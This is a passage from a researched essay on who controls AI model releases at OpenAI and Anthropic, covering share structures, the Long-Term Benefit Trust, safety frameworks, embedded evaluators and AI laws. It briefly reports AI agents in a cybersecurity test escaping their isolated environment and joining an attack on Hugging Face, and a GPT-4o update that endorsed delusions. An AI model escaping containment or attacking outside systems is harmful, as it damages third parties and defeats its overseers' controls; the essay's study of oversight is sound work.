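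The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it rushed safety testing before GPT-4o's first release. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. More time might not have helped if staff had spent it testing for weapons and cyberattack risks instead of testing how the model behaved in long conversations with vulnerable people.

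Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was harder than withdrawing the update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing a model they were attached to, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The Preparedness Framework faced a harder test in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models caused harm before their release. AI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI also resumed the tests three days after the agents crashed an internal server. A committee that reviews models only just before release would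 act too late to prevent an accident like this, but the Safety and Security Committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops its models. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it had not yet done. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also promised to revise the framework.

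OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI had other systems to catch some of the rest, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

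The framework did slow OpenAI down, and it hampered the company's research considerably. But OpenAI wrote the standard for a Critical model while it was preparing to release one, so it was both setting the standard and judging whether it had met it. Its announcement did not name the person who approved the release or mention any review by the Safety and Security Committee.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

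About a month after Astra's release, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. The researchers then sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded publicly on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

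OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what they had shared.

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

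The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. OceanGate's dismissal of David Lochridge is easier to judge, because a recording captured his argument with Stockton Rush four days earlier. No public evidence shows that Altman ordered the dismissals at OpenAI.

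Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, the dismissals could discourage its remaining staff from talking frankly to outside evaluators. The researchers said they feared this and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent monitors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI began doing so with four groups, including METR (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The dismissals also followed a dispute about the team that assesses catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Safety and Security Committee needs to know which account is right, because it can halt a dangerous model only if someone inside the company finds the danger and is willing to report it.

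## Anthropic: a founders' share and an independent trust

OpenAI's directors lost their fight with Sam Altman even though he had no special votes. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its founders, unlike Altman, have special votes, but an independent trust elects most of the board. This arrangement took its present form when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

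### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October version of its prospectus, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
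| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

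Class F is a single share with a fixed 50.1% of the vote, so Anthropic's founders cannot lose their majority by selling stock, as Mark Zuckerberg could at Meta. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which implies that the seven together own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%, less than the 2.8% at which Snap's founders could still keep a majority.

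The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, but one of those seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

### Agreement, disagreement and deadlock

If the founders and the trust both want to release a model, no shareholder can stop them, so blocking the release would take a regulator or a court. Public investors hold less than half of the general vote, and Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no general vote.

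Suppose instead that Amodei wants to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees do not vote on releases, so they would normally have to act through the directors they elected. Those four could outvote the other three, order a delay and, if Amodei refused, dismiss him. The founders' 50.1% would not help him, because ordinarily only the trust can remove the directors it elected. The four don't have to follow the trustees' wishes, but the trustees can replace them.

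This works only if the trust fills its seats, because it can lose its majority while one is vacant. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, when the pseudonymous loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust's three remaining directors could not have outvoted the other three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

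The trust's directors could use their majority to speed up a release as well as to delay one. If Amodei held a model back and they thought he was being too cautious, they could replace him with someone who would release it.

In the third case, the founders can't reach a majority on how to cast the Class F vote, so it follows the split among Class A votes, Lichtenberg reports. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F vote does too. Public investors, who normally can't decide anything, would then have real influence over three board seats and any other general vote. The founders would still have some influence because they own roughly a seventh of the Class A shares. A deadlock would not stop a release, because Amodei makes that decision as chief executive, not as a shareholder.

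### How the founders' control ends

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. There is no fixed end date, so the founders' control could last for decades. Once the share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders could replace directors only gradually, and the trust would still elect most directors.

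The trust has no end date, but others can change or overrule it. Under the original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic calls a failsafe. The public could not read the full terms until the company filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

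In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, are probably part of how they can do this.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust has a weakness that OpenAI's board did not have in 2023, because Anthropic's employees could join the founders in a formal vote to remove it, while OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave. Requiring the employees' agreement also protects the trust a little, since the founders can't remove it alone and some employees joined Anthropic for its emphasis on safety.

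### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

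The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes one reason to favour a quick release. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making new appointments. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee, and Anthropic can put an executive there because it is a controlled company. The notice gives her time to object but no veto.

Four of the five places were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus:

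- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

None of the current trustees made their name in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a group may be good at noticing that a chief executive is evasive, as OpenAI's directors thought Altman was, but it will depend on others to tell it whether a model is dangerous.

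### Who can sue to enforce the trust

The trustees, Anthropic itself and the founders' company can each go to court to enforce the trust agreement. An outside investor or group can do so only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keeps that stake throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). At the 20 November closing price, that stake would require roughly $100 billion of Class A stock. Nobody who first bought shares in the offering can qualify before November 2027.

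Delaware law gives shareholders another route. Holders of $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, can sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit with its other aims. But courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. People who fear harm from a model cannot use either route unless they own enough shares.

### Who decides on a release

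Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected Narasimhan and, apparently, Liddell.

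The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework for catastrophic risks. Under the current version, as Sharma describes it:

1. Anthropic prepares a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and its plans for managing them.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment and the resulting plans for development or release are adequate.
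3. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk rivals already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

The second step gives the founders a lot of power. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. An officer who shares the chief executive's position, financial interests and history is not much of a check on that person's decisions.

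The third step gives the trust its clearest direct power over a release. It is also stricter than the similar exceptions at Meta and OpenAI, which did not require approval from a body outside management. The argument that a release adds little to existing risk deserves that scrutiny because small additions accumulate. Suppose other companies' models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and Anthropic's next model would add 0.1 percentage points. If ten developers each justify a release on the grounds that it adds only that much, the total risk doubles.

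The trust's veto, though, depends on someone deciding that a case relies "heavily" on the comparison with rivals. If Amodei and the officer decide that it doesn't, they can approve the plans themselves. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on ordinary releases. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trustees a chance to act through their directors if they can do so in time.

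### The pause commitment

The first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The company dropped that commitment in the third version, published in February 2026. It now promises to delay only if it believes both that it is leading the race to develop AI and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

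Anthropic gave several reasons:

1. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be less safe.
2. Tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.
3. Some of the strongest safeguards, especially against theft by governments, may be impossible for one company to build alone.
4. Governments had not introduced the rules that Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage.

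In place of the old commitment, the company promised regular risk reports, a public plan for improving its safeguards, and separate recommendations for the whole industry.

Chris Painter of the evaluator METR replied that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. This objection is strongest against the second reason, because a company that requires clear proof of danger before it stops will usually continue when tests are ambiguous.

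The first reason is more persuasive, because a pause by one company may only send its customers to a rival. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause matters most when competitors are close, and that is when the new policy no longer holds Anthropic to it. Anthropic had also announced a $30 billion investment earlier in the month it changed the policy. The investment shows how much the company had to lose by stopping, though not that investors demanded the change.

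OpenAI's pause over Astra in August 2026 was short and incomplete, but it shows that a leading developer can slow down alone without immediately falling behind.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus treats slowing the development of the most advanced models as something the whole industry must do together. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic has told investors that it needs to speed up the process that most worries its critics.

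### Claude Mythos and other restricted releases

Anthropic's best-known restriction came in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of large technology and security companies and about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

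Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, showed that the danger was real. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the whole attack.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. The model was expensive to run, and the company was short of computing power. Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for its previous best model, so a small number of wealthy customers suited the company. The announcement also advertised the model's abilities and strengthened ties with companies that buy a lot of AI. All this would have made the restriction cost Anthropic less, but a general release would probably still have brought in more customers. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic taking the danger seriously and finding a profitable way to respond.

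Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so management could have reversed the decision without breaking the policy. The decision therefore shows what the founders chose to do, but little about what the policy or the trust could have made them do.

Restricted access also proved hard to enforce. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model through one of Anthropic's suppliers. By November 2026 Anthropic was introducing Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

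An earlier delay probably cost the company more. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it already had a huge audience when Anthropic launched Claude publicly in March 2023. The 2022 decision is better evidence that the founders would give up money for safety, but Anthropic was then a small research company without today's obligations.

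### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

Sharma suggests a test for any company that promises to delay dangerous products, in which its finance chief works out the effect of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Published figures allow a rough version for Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, or about $17 billion every 90 days. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover 90 days of commitments nearly seven times over. Anthropic would also keep earning from its existing models.

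A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, covering them would take more than 13 years of revenue. The company has therefore bet on rapid growth, which depends on releasing better models.

Some of Anthropic's financing may also depend on growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A supplier with no votes can therefore make it expensive to delay a release. Google has since paid about $10 billion for shares, which reduced the amount Anthropic can still request.

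### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic was about to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

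Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably did not share one view of what Anthropic should do. The number of signatures also doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are. Public evidence does support the statement's main charge, that Anthropic is inconsistent. The company has described AI as a possible catastrophe and still plans to use AI to speed up AI research.

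Anthropic's general answer, given long before the statement, is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have careful developers at the front. That could justify building dangerous models if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead. It has restricted a valuable model and given outside evaluators unusual access. But the argument would justify almost any release as long as a rival was slightly less careful, and the founders are the main judges of whether it is true.

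### Mission guardians and the Harvard argument

Two Harvard legal scholars question whether a body like the trust can work at all. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI raise money from investors who want profit, then let guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission.
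2. Benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors can't ordinarily replace them.
3. Guardians may therefore do too little, by giving in to investors, founders and employees who own shares.
4. They may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.

The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream permanently, against the board's wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman.

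Two cases are a small sample, and their outcomes may have more to do with badly planned confrontations than with guardians in general. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had worked with Unilever for about two decades before the dispute. Fried also discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that Anthropic had avoided such a disaster, perhaps because a supermajority of investors could dismiss the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". This power limits the harm guardians can do to investors, but it also makes guardians less likely to resist them. A trustee who blocked a very profitable release would have to worry about losing the trust itself.

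The Class F share, which came later, partly solves this problem. Outside investors can't win a general vote against united founders, so a hedge fund that wanted faster releases could not take over the company. But if the founders and employees can overrule the trust, it is most vulnerable to the people whose release decisions it is supposed to check.

The founders also fit Fried and Reiter's description of guardians. They chose themselves, no one can vote away their controlling share, and they decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Unlike the trustees, they run the company and own a large amount of its stock.

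Their pledge to give most of that stock away reduces the financial temptation, but also what a mistake would cost them. In Bebchuk and Kastiel's model, a founder with 1.4% of Anthropic, about what each co-founder owns, would accept a loss to the company of up to about $7 billion for a private benefit worth $100 million. After giving away 80% of the shares, the same founder would accept a loss of up to about $35 billion. The private benefit might be the satisfaction of delaying a dangerous model or of reaching a historic breakthrough first, and the structure protects either choice.

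Fried and Reiter raise another problem that no share class can fix. Guardians at one or two companies will achieve little if rivals without guardians take the opportunities those companies turn down. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment. If this reasoning is correct, even a trust with an unconditional veto could protect the public only from Anthropic's own models.

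## How boards, internal vetoes and regulators performed

In most of the cases where a product caused harm, someone had objected before the harm occurred.

| Release | Source of control | Who could have stopped it beforehand | Who objected | What happened | What finally changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate's Titan | Rush's several offices and his investment | Board; Coast Guard, had OceanGate applied | Two senior employees and outside experts | Five deaths | The implosion |
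| Boeing's 737 MAX | No controlling founder | Management, board, FAA | Some engineers | 346 deaths | Groundings after the second crash |
| Uber's test cars | Professional managers, after Kalanick left | Management, board | A testing manager | One death | The death |
| Cruise's robotaxis | General Motors | General Motors, California regulators | San Francisco's emergency services | A car dragged a pedestrian | California's suspension of permits |
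| Waymo's robotaxis | Votes of Alphabet's founders | Management; California regulators | Austin's schools, after release | Few serious crashes, but illegal passing of school buses | Federal investigation and recall |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Musk's standing and large minority stake | Management, board; in Europe, national authorities | Some engineers, according to former staff | Fatal crashes and traffic violations | Federal investigations and recalls |
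| SpaceX's Starship | Musk's majority of votes | FAA | FAA in 2020, pilots' union in 2025 | Explosions, but no injuries to the public | FAA conditions on later flights |
| Grok's image editing | Musk's control of xAI | Management | No one on the public record | Sexualised images, some of children | Public outcry and threatened bans |
| Meta's companion chatbots | Zuckerberg's majority of votes | Management, board | Child safety managers | Rules that allowed romantic chats with minors | Press reports and a lawsuit |
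| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Altman's standing | Management, Safety and Security Committee | Some expert testers | A model that endorsed delusions | Its behaviour in public use |
| OpenAI's Astra | Altman's standing | Management, Safety and Security Committee | No one on the public record | Release 27 days after the first warning | New safeguards |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | The founders' positions and standing | Management; the trust, through its directors | No one on the public record | Restricted release | Management's own judgment |

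The table probably makes checks look weaker than they are, because a release that someone stopped in time leaves no accident to investigate. The public knows that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice asked for a delay only because its chair testified in a lawsuit. But in the cases where harm occurred, internal objections had rarely changed the plan. One exception was at OceanGate, where an engineer's refusal delayed the 2019 expedition and the company then fired him.

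### What boards need

Lack of information was the most common weakness. Directors at OceanGate, Uber and OpenAI depended on the chief executive for facts about his own decisions, and Boeing's directors received no regular reports on aircraft safety. This is also the easiest weakness to fix, because a board committee can hire its own engineers and get test results directly from the people who ran the tests.

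Directors also need the power to remove the chief executive. SpaceX's board lacks it, and at Meta Zuckerberg could undo his removal by replacing the directors. However, *Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, describes a "substantial number" of founders who resigned under pressure despite having significant or even controlling voting power. The pressure came from poor results, legal trouble, employees, the public or the founders' own personal problems. A founder whose presence is damaging the company may do better by stepping down.

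Aran and Pollman add that these pressures have limits and that an ousted founder may return. The pressures also tend to build after something has gone wrong. Before a release, a founder with a popular product and a rising share price faces little pressure to leave, even if the product is dangerous.

Finally, a board needs enough staff and money to stay with the company after it acts. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not keep the employees. A board can prepare by choosing a successor, deciding what it will tell staff, and getting major business partners to agree in advance not to hire the whole team. Partners may refuse, so a board should also be able to delay a single release without dismissing anyone.

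### NASA's technical authority

An internal veto is more likely to hold if the person who has it reports to someone other than the manager who wants the release, is hard to fire, and can require any override to be recorded. NASA built a system of this kind after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts.

A piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found in its *Report* that the shuttle programme was responsible for cost, schedule and safety at once, and that safety staff depended on the programme for money. It recommended an independent authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would own the technical requirements, decide on all exceptions to them, and have no responsibility for cost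 or schedule.

NASA first gave this power to selected engineers under its chief engineer. It later reorganised the system into three authorities, for engineering, safety and health. The system works roughly as follows:

1. A programme manager runs the project and is responsible for its cost and schedule.
2. The technical authorities report through a separate chain of command, and the programme does not control their funding.
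3. The manager needs their agreement to relax a requirement they own or to accept a significant safety risk.
4. If the risk is to people's lives, those people or their representatives must also consent.
5. Anyone who still disagrees can file a formal dissent, which goes up both chains of command and can reach NASA's administrator.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight, because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overrode them. He argued that a crew with a damaged shuttle could take shelter on the International Space Station, and that a long delay would create schedule pressure later. The two officials accepted that the crew had a refuge and did not appeal. The shuttle flew safely in July.

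Griffin knew about the objections, took responsibility by name and gave his reasons before the launch, though one safe flight does not prove that he was right. At Meta, by contrast, staff heard second-hand that "Mark" had rejected parental controls and had no formal record of his reasons.

The system's later record is mixed. In August 2024 NASA's engineering and safety officials agreed with its managers that Boeing's Starliner capsule should return from the space station without its crew, although Boeing argued that it was safe. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, and blamed poor leadership and gaps in testing as well as faulty hardware. The technical authorities had not stopped NASA from launching two astronauts in a capsule whose thrusters it did not understand well enough.

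A company could copy most of this system, but a founder-controlled company would need to send the last appeal to an independent board committee rather than to the founder. The same committee could protect the person with the veto. European banking law already prevents a bank from removing its head of risk without the approval of the board members who supervise management. The fourth step is harder to copy because astronauts can consent to a risk, but nobody in the meeting represents a pedestrian near a robotaxi.

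### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have started letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators have no veto, but they can check a developer's claims against its own records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is insufficient and could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

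Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in October 2026. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto their reports (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The lack of a veto is an improvement on the earlier terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have blocked from publication, although it did not do so or redact anything.

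In its first major assessment under close access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

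Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and a faster race might itself be dangerous. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment because they can't check most of the evidence.

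The assessment produced a useful disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Without an outside review, the public would have had only Anthropic's view of whether the threshold had been crossed.

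OpenAI gives its four assessors less access than Altman promised. In September he promised evaluators "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, says the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

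Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes one of the more restrictive terms of the arrangement, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

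Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Restricting conversations matters because documents may omit the doubts that staff share with each other. Uber's and Boeing's records contained warnings that an outsider could have found only by knowing whom to ask.

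More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control, several evaluators per company, and no other significant business between evaluator and developer. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but if it runs past the launch date, the public will learn of the danger only after the release.

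Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This gives directors a source of information that does not pass through Altman, and other companies could do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions. Giving evaluators a veto would solve that problem, but a company that chooses its own evaluators could then choose lenient ones.

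### What the AI laws require

None of the four main laws on advanced AI models requires a regulator's approval before release.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.
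- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
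- The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

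New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

The American laws mainly enforce promises that developers write for themselves. A company that breaks its framework can be fined in California, but it can usually avoid this by weakening the framework first and publishing its reasons. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that xAI followed its rule about how often a model may lie, even if the rule is far too lenient.

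The fines are also small compared with the revenue from a release. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a new model raised such a company's revenue by 10%, or about $18 million a day, a $1 million fine would cancel less than an hour and a half of the gain. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would cancel about 110 days of it. The fines matter somewhat more once the cost of running the model is included, but a company that doubts it will be caught will give them less weight. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent than either fine, as it was for Cruise when California suspended its permits.

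### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York has opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act.

Federal policy on safety testing has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

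1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Like NASA's, the design gives people who check the work a way to reach top leaders. But the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

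The fourth layer is weakest where a founder has the most control. Musk and Zuckerberg can each choose most or all of the directors who would sit on the committee, so a committee member who blocked a release could lose their seat.

### Sunset clauses

Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) argues that AI is too consequential for "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public. Open MIC, which campaigns among investors, wanted them to demand better terms before AI companies went public, when investors had the most bargaining power. Anthropic has since gone public with no fixed end date for its founders' control.

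A sunset clause would make founder control temporary, though none of the usual triggers depends on safety. A clause could end the founder's extra votes after a serious accident, but the founder would then have a strong reason to conceal one.

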